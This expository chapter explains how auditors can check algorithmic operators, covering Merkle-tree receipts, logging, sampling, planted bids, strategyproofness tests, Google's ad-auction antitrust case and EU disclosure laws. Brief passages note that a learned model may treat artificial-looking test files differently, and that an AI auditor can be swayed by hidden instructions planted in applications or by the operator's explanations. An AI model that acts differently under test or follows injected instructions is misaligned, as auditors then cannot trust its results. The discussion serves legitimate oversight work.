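An auditor needs records that the operator can't rewrite. Signed receipts, like the arrival stamps for the laboratory's queue, partly meet this need. If Gita holds a receipt for her 8:10 job, the operator can't deny receiving the job, but it could still give the auditor a list that leaves the job out.

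To prevent this, the operator can publish a single number that fixes the whole list. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. These serve as fingerprints, because nobody should be able to find two messages with the same hash. With four receipts, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes the receipts of Farid, Gita, Hugo and Iris, which gives the fingerprints *f*, *g*, *h* and *i*.
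2. It hashes *f* and *g* together to get *fg*, and *h* and *i* together to get *hi*.
3. It hashes *fg* and *hi* together and publishes the result, the root.

To check that her receipt is on the list, Gita needs only *f* and *hi* from the operator. She hashes her receipt to get *g*, combines it with *f* to get *fg*, and combines that with *hi*. If the result matches the published root, her receipt is on the list. Each doubling of the list adds one number to this check, so she would need 17 numbers for a list of 100,000 participants.

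If the operator changed Iris's time from 8:30 to 8:00, *i*, *hi* and the root would all change, and the list would no longer match the published number. If the operator left Gita out, it could not supply numbers that lead from her receipt to the root. The operator can settle disputes about missing receipts in advance by publishing the whole bottom row. Anyone can then rebuild the root from the four fingerprints, and Gita can prove that hers is missing by showing her signed receipt. As with hashed bids, each receipt should contain a random number so that outsiders can't guess its contents.

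The operator has to publish the root where everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper. Otherwise it could show Gita one root and the auditor another. Receipts also don't help a customer whose request the operator refuses to acknowledge, and the operator can issue receipts to invented customers. Even a complete and accurate list shows only what went into the system, so the auditor still has to check what the operator did with it.

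### What a re-run needs

If the rule is fixed code, an auditor can run it again on the recorded inputs. My School DC says that when two students compete for a school, its program compares first their preferences, such as having a sibling there, and then their random lottery numbers. Anyone with the students' school lists, the preferences, the number of seats and the lottery numbers could recompute every assignment.

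People already re-run this lottery for other purposes. My School DC re-ran the 2025 lottery without the priority that some schools give to disadvantaged children, and found that 135 of the 3,580 eligible students had done better because of the priority. Michael Quinn, a researcher at Syracuse University, reconstructed the 2020 and 2023 lotteries for three-year-olds and swapped applications, seats and rules between the two years, one at a time. Disadvantaged applicants' chances of an offer at the participating schools had risen by 16 percentage points, and the new rules accounted for more than half of the increase. Quinn calculated each child's chance of a match, but an auditor checking the actual matches would also need the lottery numbers the children were given.

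An AI operator has to keep more.

| What to log | What could otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including any earlier cases the model read | a changed file, or a precedent that influenced the answer |
| The model version, identified by a fingerprint of its weights | an update made to help someone |
| Every instruction and setting | an order to favour long-standing customers |
| The random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices | a choice passed off as chance |
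| The output of every run, including the ones the operator discarded | repeated runs until the right person came first |

The operator should publish a root for these logs every day, so it can't write a more flattering version when the auditor arrives. As with execution proofs, a re-run on another type of chip may give a different result when two options are nearly tied, even with a full log.

A log of the model's work also leaves out actions people take outside the model. The Office of the District of Columbia Auditor recommended that the parks department require staff to record a reason for every manual registration and have a supervisor review the process. The equivalent for an AI operator is a record of every time someone overrode the model, with that person's name and reason.

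### Checking everything or a sample

A computer can recompute a whole city's school matching, and checking only part of it would save little because each student's place depends on other students' lists. Sampling is useful when each check takes a person's time, such as finding out whether a family lives at its stated address or reading a long housing file to judge whether the model's assessment was reasonable.

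If a fraction *p* of decisions are faulty and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are faulty, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one fault. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of decisions are faulty, though there could still be almost 200 faults among 20,000 decisions. The formula assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at. If she misses half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to 78%.

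A small sample is likely to detect rule-breaking when it is common. In Chicago's school audit, 38% of the admissions failed, so five random checks would have found at least one failure 91% of the time. But the auditors examined every admission, which also showed how widely the failures were spread. Education Week (2018) reported that an estimated 93% of the 421 schools had at least one failure, and CBS News' *CPS Inspector General Report Exposes Improper Admissions, Failed Background Checks* reported that close to half had at least 15 improperly enrolled students.

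Favours for a few people are much harder to find by random sampling. Suppose a district places 20,000 students and grants seven favours, the number that Washington officials approved in 2015. A random sample of 300 has a 10% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 7,000 students, or 19,000 if there were only one favour.

The camp audit shows the same problem. The auditors drew random samples of 25 households to check residency documents. In 2024, 2,795 households had children in the camps, so a random sample of 25 would have had about a 9% chance of including at least one of the ten employees who got places early. The auditors found all ten because they had a theory about who might benefit and a list of those people.

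Auditors can also focus on the decisions with the most at stake. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 auctions and overcharges the winner in only one of the ten largest. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that auction, but an auditor who always checks the ten largest will find it. She should still add some random checks, or the operator could safely cheat in the eleventh-largest. She must draw the random sample after the operator can no longer change its records, or it could correct the chosen cases first.

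### Planted bids and applications

An auditor can also take part herself. Suppose an operator announces a second-price auction with a reserve of 4, and the auditor regularly bids 10. If she never pays less than 7 and often pays exactly 7, the real reserve is probably 7. Paying 7 once would not show this, because a rival could have bid 7. If the auditor controls every bid, a single wrong price is enough to show that the operator broke its rules, but she must be sure that no real bidder took part.

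An auditor can also find out whether the operator uses the winner's own bid to set the price without knowing anyone else's bid. The auditor bids either 10 or 12 in each auction, chosen at random. Suppose the best competing bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20.

| | Bid of 10 | Bid of 12 | Extra cost per extra win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions won | 50% | 60% | |
| Average cost per auction entered, honest operator | 2.50 | 3.60 | 11 |
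| Average cost per auction entered, operator that charges the full bid | 5.00 | 7.20 | 22 |

The last column is evidence of cheating. The extra wins come from auctions in which the best competing bid was between 10 and 12, so under the stated rule they should cost between 10 and 12 each, however the rivals bid. Over a large number of auctions, the chance of a figure of 22 under that rule is negligible. An increase in the average price per win is not evidence of cheating, because the average rises from 5 to 6 even when the operator is honest.

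Lahaie, Deng and colleagues designed tests that slightly change one bidder's bids in second-price auctions with reserve prices (cited in Milionis and Pires, 2026, *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*). A simple test of this kind can miss an operator that raises the reserve for people who bid high in the past. To detect that, an auditor could have one group of accounts bid 12 for a month and another bid 10, then have both bid 12. If the first group now pays more, the operator is probably raising that group's reserve because of its earlier bids.

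Operators may recognise testers and treat only them honestly. A new account, a strange pattern of bids or a payment card shared by several accounts could reveal a tester. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A learned model might also treat artificial-looking files differently, even if nobody designed it to. The auditor can make her tests harder to detect by recruiting established bidders and asking them to vary their usual bids slightly.

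A planted school application could also take a real child's place. The auditor could avoid this by applying only to schools with empty seats, but that would not reveal favouritism, because nobody needs a favour to get into those schools. Testers can detect only how the operator treats people like them. In the camp lottery, the favours went to employees, so an invented family would have had an honest draw and noticed nothing.

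### Testing a rule from the outside

Sometimes an operator keeps its rule secret and promises only that honesty is every participant's best strategy. An auditor then can't recompute the results, but she can look for cases where a participant would have done better by lying.

*Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments* (Kang and Parkes, 2006) proposes a verifier, a program placed between the participants and the operator. It forwards the participants' reports, receives each result before it takes effect, and can veto that result. Kang and Parkes call the verifier passive because it enters no bids of its own.

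In a strategy-proof mechanism with payments, each participant's menu is in effect a price list that her own report can't change. The verifier therefore groups all cases in which a participant faced the same reports from the others, and checks that a single price list could explain each group.

In one of Kang and Parkes's examples, two bidders compete for two identical items. In each row below, the bidder's rival reported a value of 4 for one item and 9 for both.

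| Auction | Her value for one item | Her value for both | Items she gets | What she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Each result looks acceptable on its own, but in the fourth auction the bidder pays 10 for items worth 10 to her and gains nothing. If she had reported the values from the second auction, she would have won one item for 5 and gained 0.50. The verifier vetoes the result because reporting her true values was not her best strategy.

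In the first three auctions, the operator charged each winner the value that the other bidder lost because of her, as in the shared-server example. Under that rule, the last bidder should have paid 9. But the verifier would have accepted any price up to 9.50, because nothing it had seen ruled those prices out. It can prove that a mechanism is strategy-proof only after seeing every possible combination of reports.

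Matching cases also become rare as the number of participants grows. With four bidders and ten possible values each, the verifier may have to keep 1,000 histories. Ten are enough if it is known that only the highest competing bid affects the price. In Kang and Parkes's experiments, catching a flawed mechanism took hundreds of auctions in some settings, but was almost immediate when the verifier could also require that no bidder prefer another's items at the other's price.

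The method assumes that the mechanism is fixed and always gives the same result for the same reports. A learned model violates this assumption if the operator updates it or if its outputs involve randomness, and the verifier could then reject an operator that had done what it promised.

Milionis and Pires study an auditor who can choose everyone's bids and run the mechanism as often as she likes. Their test relies on a result of Roger Myerson's, which says that a strategy-proof mechanism never gives a bidder less because she bid more. In its basic form, the test works like this:

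1. Pick a bidder at random, and random bids for everyone else.
2. Pick a low bid and a high bid for the chosen bidder, and run the mechanism with each.
3. Reject the mechanism if the high bid gets her less than the low one.
4. Repeat, and accept the mechanism if no run leads to a rejection.

Suppose a mechanism has *n* bidders and can be made strategy-proof only by changing its results for at least a fraction *ε* of all combinations of bids. Milionis and Pires prove that about *n*/*ε* runs are enough to detect, with a probability of at least two thirds, that the mechanism is not strategy-proof, and that no test can do much better. Both statements leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With *ε* = 1%, *n*/*ε* is 1,000 for 10 bidders and 100,000 for 1,000 bidders.

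The number of runs has to grow with the number of bidders because the mechanism may break the rule for only one of them. If it gives Gita less when she bids more but handles every other bidder correctly, the auditor can detect this only by comparing two runs that differ in Gita's bid alone. Finding a single bad combination of bids is impractical in a large auction, since even with only two possible bids per bidder, it takes on the order of 2ⁿ runs for n bidders, which is more than a billion for 30 bidders.

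This basic test ignores prices, so an operator that announced a second-price auction but charged winners their full bids would pass. Milionis and Pires also give tests that include prices, one of which needs about as many runs as the basic test. In these tests, *ε* can refer to the combinations of bids that occur in practice, so faults in unrealistic cases count less.

An auditor who uses these tests needs a copy of the mechanism, and the operator could give her one that passes while using a worse one for customers. An execution proof could rule that out. But neither approach can show that the operator followed a particular rule, since even a rule that always gives Dov the object for free would pass every test. If the operator has announced a second-price auction, a failed test still proves that it broke that rule. An auditor who knows the rule and has the bids should recompute the price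 instead.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An operator that hires its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. The parks department could not do this because the city council appoints the D.C. Auditor, who decided to examine the camp lottery without a request from the department. An auditor who sees only the operator's files can check whether they are consistent, but may not notice what they leave out. The D.C. Auditor got the list of employees from another agency.

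The school lottery's audit is less independent. Its results go to the Common Lottery Board, and in 2026 six of the board's seven voting members came from the public-school system or charter schools, whose enrolments the audit checks. These members have an interest in the audit finding few problems. But the published figures include unfavourable results, such as a rise in improper enrolments from 155 in 2020–21 to 337 in 2021–22.

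Insiders can also help with audits. WTTW News reported that Chicago's inspector general carried out the school audit with the district's admissions office. That office had a stake in the findings, but it knew how admissions were supposed to work, and the audit was not lenient. Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee success, since Boston miscalculated its admission scores again after an external audit.

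A public body could reasonably choose the auditor for a fixed term and require the operator to pay her fee whatever she finds. Courts sometimes appoint monitors on similar terms. The auditor also needs the right to publish her findings and to get data from people other than the operator. Participants need protection from her, because she may see every losing bid or every family's file.

An AI system could do much of the reading. Suppose it examines all 20,000 files in the district with seven favours, recognises each favour with a probability of 60%, and wrongly flags 1% of the proper files. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of catching at least one favour, compared with 10% for the random sample of 300, and people will have to look at only about 204 files.

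An AI auditor's mistakes may not be independent of the operator's. If both run on the same model, as the AI manager of Anthropic's shop and its operator did, both may accept the same bad argument or follow the same hidden instruction in an application. An AI auditor should therefore use a different model. It should also see the evidence without the operator's explanations, because such explanations made Claude Fable more lenient when it audited trading orders. A short program is better than an AI auditor for any check it can do.

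People also need to measure how much the AI auditor misses, which they can do by planting faulty decisions among the files and counting how many it finds. If it finds 30 out of 50, its detection rate for faults of that kind is about 60%. Its rate for real favours may be lower, because an official who grants one will usually try to make the file look normal.

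## What courts and regulators can make an operator disclose

An auditor without legal powers sees only the records that the operator or someone else chooses to share. Courts and regulators can compel further disclosure. The best-documented example is Google's business of selling advertising space on other companies' websites, where lawsuits have brought out internal papers and sworn testimony. In September 2026, a judge ordered changes to how Google's auctions treat its rivals.

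### How an ad reaches a newspaper's website

Suppose a newspaper has one advertising space to fill each time a reader opens a page. It uses an ad server, the software that decides which ad appears. Google's is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), now part of Google Ad Manager. The sale takes a fraction of a second:

1. The newspaper collects bids from rival exchanges, often through Prebid, an open-source program, and DFP asks Google's own exchange, AdX, for a bid.
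2. AdX invites bids from buying tools, which act for advertisers. Google Ads, formerly AdWords, is one of them.
3. DFP compares the best AdX bid with the rivals' bids and with any ads the newspaper has sold directly, and picks one. The code for this step is DFP's final auction logic.
4. The advertiser pays, AdX keeps about a fifth, and the newspaper gets the rest.

Google acts for newspapers selling ad space, runs the market and acts for many of the buyers. According to PPC Land's *DOJ and Google file final remedies proposals in ad tech antitrust case*, the government said in its brief that the final auction logic is used for the ads on more than 90% of the world's websites.

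In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in the two markets together. The ruling covers open-web display ads, roughly the banner ads on ordinary websites.

### Rules that openly favoured Google

Under a policy called First Look, AdX could buy an ad space before rival exchanges could bid on it, as long as AdX beat a price based on what the rivals had paid in the past. If a rival had paid an average of $2 per thousand showings, AdX could take the space at $2.10, even if the rival would have paid $4 for this reader.

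When newspapers began collecting rival exchanges' bids in advance, Google's ad exchange, AdX, had an advantage known as Last Look. It received the best rival bid before its own bidders had to beat it. If that bid was $3, AdX could win at $3.01, while the rival had to bid without knowing what AdX would offer. In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services, and this advance information was part of the case.

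Some newspapers protected themselves by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Google's Unified Pricing Rules ended this in 2019.

Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) reports that the liability ruling found that policies like these strengthened Google's monopoly at the publishers' expense. Google's *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* offers to drop the pricing rules for open-web display ads and not to use First Look or Last Look, which the company says it phased out years ago.

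The industry knew about all three policies while they were in force. An auction that gave AdX the last look followed its rule, so the newspaper was complaining about the rule itself.

### Changes that nobody announced

In December 2020, a group of states led by Texas filed a separate suit against Google. Their complaint describes a secret programme called Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, when Google was telling publishers that AdX ran a second-price auction. According to the states, when Google Ads had the two highest bids, it sometimes withheld the lower one from the exchange. The publisher then received less, but the winning advertiser still paid as if the lower bid had counted. Google Ads pooled the difference and used it to raise its customers' bids in other auctions that they would otherwise have lost to buyers using rival tools.

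Here is a simplified example with two auctions, leaving out fees. In the first, Ella bids 10 and Dov 8, both through Google Ads, and the best outside bid is 5. In the second, two outside buyers bid 9 and 7, and Ella bids 6.

| | Announced rule | With the secret programme |
|---|---|---|
| First auction: winner pays | Ella, 8 | Ella, 8 |
| First auction: newspaper gets | 8 | 5 |
| Second auction: winner pays | outside buyer, 7 | Ella, 6 |
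| Second auction: newspaper gets | 7 | 9 |
| Newspaper's total | 15 | 14 |

The programme takes 3 from the first auction and spends it on the second. The newspaper loses 1 overall, and the outside buyer loses an auction he should have won. Each loss has an innocent explanation. Ella has no complaint, because she never pays more than the rule allows.

Google's ad exchange, AdX, applied the second-price rule correctly to the bids it received. A zero-knowledge proof of its result would have been valid despite the manipulation, which happened in Google's buying tool before the bids reached AdX. Google broke its stated rule only if "second-price auction" meant an auction among all the bids advertisers had placed with Google, rather than just those that reached AdX.

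This account of how the programme worked is an allegation from the states' complaint. In its answer, Google acknowledged that the programme existed and that it had not disclosed the details to publishers. The public learned of the programme in April 2021, about eight years after it began, because someone had failed to redact a court filing properly. AdExchanger's *Dominance And Collusion* reports that a New York judge also unsealed most of the states' complaint, although Google argued that privacy required the redactions.

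The complaint describes another programme, Reserve Price Optimization, which used a buyer's past bids to set a separate minimum price for that buyer. A buyer who bid their true value of 10 in a second-price auction might later face a minimum of 9. The states say Google told nobody about the programme at first. Auditors could have detected it by planting bids, but they would have needed accounts on both sides of the market to detect Bernanke.

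In a case separate from the Virginia one, a court found that Google had raised search-ad prices in small steps, and in 2025 it ordered the company to publicly disclose material changes to its search-ad auctions. A secret material change would now violate that order, but somebody would still have to discover it. Google could also argue that none of twenty 1% increases was material, although together they would raise prices by 22%.

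### The fight over the auction code

In the Virginia case, the *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* from the Justice Department and 17 states would have required Google to separate the final auction logic from the rest of DFP and release it under an open-source licence. Google would also have had to sell AdX and, if competition did not recover, the rest of DFP.

In its brief before the remedies trial, the Department of Justice called AdX and the final auction logic the two "chief weapons" of Google's unlawful campaign. After the trial, the department argued that open-sourcing the logic was feasible and that relying on conduct rules alone would bog the court down in oversight. A software expert had estimated that the work would take 24 months. Grant Whitmore, an industry witness quoted in the department's trial slides, called the open-source plan "a great start".

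Google replied in its post-trial brief that the open-source plan was damaging and unworkable. It offered to share data that would let publishers see how the final logic treated them. It also argued that the plaintiffs' only real reason for wanting a sale was that they did not trust Google to obey the court, and that this was not a lawful ground for breaking up a company.

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected the sale of Google's AdX, the open-sourcing of the auction logic and the possible later sale of DFP. The two-page order gives no reasons, according to Rijo (2026) in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. Two weeks later, Brinkema unsealed the 106-page opinion behind the order, in which she calls divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

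According to Montoya, who criticises the ruling, Judge Brinkema refused a break-up because she thought it would be too complex, rules on data sharing and interoperability would do the same job, and the law does not use divestiture to remedy unlawful tying. She also held the lack of a buyer against the plaintiffs. Montoya objects that Google had repeatedly replaced one discredited tactic with another. Timing may also have mattered, since Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* on the closing arguments reports the judge's remark that conduct rules could go ahead during an appeal but a sale would be harder to enforce.

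The open-source plan would have let a newspaper check much more of its auctions, but not everything. The code would have shown exactly how DFP compares an AdX bid with a rival's, how long it waits for late bids and how it breaks ties. With a record of the bids, the newspaper could have recomputed any sale. But published code doesn't prove that Google's servers run the same code, so the newspaper would also have needed an attestation or an execution proof. And a licence for DFP's final logic would not have exposed Project Bernanke, which worked inside Google Ads.

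### What the court accepted, and who will check it

Brinkema accepted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, with changes. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid and send real-time AdX bids to rival ad servers. The court also required Google to share data and barred it from using bidding practices that favour its own products. During the remedies phase, Google agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work.

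The rules will last six years, as Google wanted, instead of the fifteen the plaintiffs asked for. Brinkema also refused almost all the provisions against retaliation. That refusal could make violations harder to find, since a newspaper that suspects a rigged auction may hesitate to complain about the company that runs its ad server.

A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. A court-appointed monitor is an outsider who checks and reports on whether a company obeys a court order. The company can't dismiss her, but she can see only what the order entitles her to see.

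The two sides disagree about that entitlement. On 2 October they filed a 41-page draft of the final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The draft gives both versions of each disputed passage in brackets, without supporting arguments. The disputes include the monitor's authority, rights to data, the deadlines and how far the rules apply outside the United States. The plaintiffs also want a section on enforcement, which Google leaves out as unnecessary. In its post-trial brief, Google had promised the monitor the data, technology and access to employees "needed to show trust", but that wording doesn't specify who decides what is needed.

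As of 6 October, the judge had not signed a final judgment. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government may still appeal the refusal to order a break-up.

The monitor's access to raw records matters because Google could favour AdX without changing the auction rule. The government wanted the judgment to cover several such methods, including delaying rivals' messages, altering the information they receive and limiting how many bids they can make. Suppose a rival exchange bids $9 and AdX bids $7, but DFP's request reaches the rival late, so the rival's bid misses the deadline. DFP then correctly picks AdX's $7 bid, the highest it has, and a log of the bids it received shows nothing wrong. The monitor would have to compare DFP's time stamps with the rival's to find the delay.

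The draft covers only open-web display ads sold through open or private auctions, with one exception for direct deals. It leaves out search ads, social media, mobile apps and streaming television. A monitor's task is to check Google's conduct against the judgment, so a newspaper that doubted a single sale would depend on the monitor's willingness to look into it.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

European law requires operators to disclose some information even if no one sues. Anyone checking a particular auction would need unaltered records of the bids, the payments and the rule in force at the time.

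Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

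The list includes AI systems that assign students to schools or judge who is eligible for essential public benefits. It covers the targeting of job advertisements but not advertising auctions in general. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A school district that runs deferred acceptance as ordinary code therefore probably has no duty under the Act to log anything, but a district that uses a language model to rank applicants does.

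Even where the duty applies, the logs may not contain enough to reproduce a decision. Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. An operator could comply without recording the model's full input, its hidden instructions or any discarded runs.

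The required six months is also a short time to keep logs. The favours in Washington's school lottery took about two years to become public, and by then an operator that kept its logs only as long as required could have deleted them.

Authorities can ask for the logs, but the EU AI Act gives no such right to a family whose child was denied a place. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An explanation of one child's result doesn't show whether the system applied the same rule to the other children.

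### Payment data under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and Google has had to comply with it since 7 March 2024. Under Articles 5(9) and 5(10), Google must, on request, tell an advertiser every day, free of charge, what she paid for each ad, what the publisher received, and how Google calculated the amounts. Publishers have a matching right to learn what the advertiser paid. Each side can refuse to let the other see its figure, in which case Google provides only a daily average.

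These duties address the kind of gap that Project Bernanke allegedly created. In the example's first auction, Ella paid 8 and the newspaper received 5. If both agreed to share their figures, they would find a difference of 3 that no announced fee explained.

The law requires daily information about each ad, and a single ad may take part in thousands of auctions in a day. Over the two auctions, Ella paid 14 and the newspaper received 14, so a daily total would have hidden the manipulation. Detecting it would require separate figures for each auction.

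Neither figure shows whether the right bidder won, because the losing bids are missing. Article 6(8) also gives advertisers and publishers access to Google's performance measurement tools and to the data they need to verify the advertising inventory themselves. That helps them check, for example, that an ad appeared where Google said it did. This access doesn't clearly extend to competing bids, which the bidders would have good reason to keep secret.

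### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It has applied to the first group of them, including Google Search and YouTube, since August 2023. Under Article 37, the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor may not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the findings.

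An auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act has enough access to examine an ad auction, but the audit covers the duties in the Act, such as removing illegal content, assessing risks to society and keeping a public archive of ads. None of these duties requires a platform to charge advertisers the price set by the auction rule. The archive shows who paid for an ad and how many people saw it, but not the bids. A platform could therefore pass its audits while overcharging auction winners. Google's ad exchange, AdX, is not one of the audited services in any case.

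| Law | When it applies | Who gets the information | Could it settle one auction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses | authorities, on request | only if the operator logged far more than the minimum, and most ad auctions fall outside |
| Digital Markets Act, payment data | to Google since 7 March 2024 | advertisers and publishers | it could expose unexplained gaps in payments, but not a wrong winner |
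| Digital Services Act, audits | to the first very large platforms since August 2023 | the auditor, with a public report | no, because auction rules are outside the audit |

The European Commission could go further when it enforces the Digital Markets Act. It can demand a gatekeeper's data and algorithms, send in outside experts and order the company to keep documents. It could then, in principle, reconstruct an auction from the individual bids. But it would have to suspect something early enough to order Google to keep the bid records before Google deleted them.
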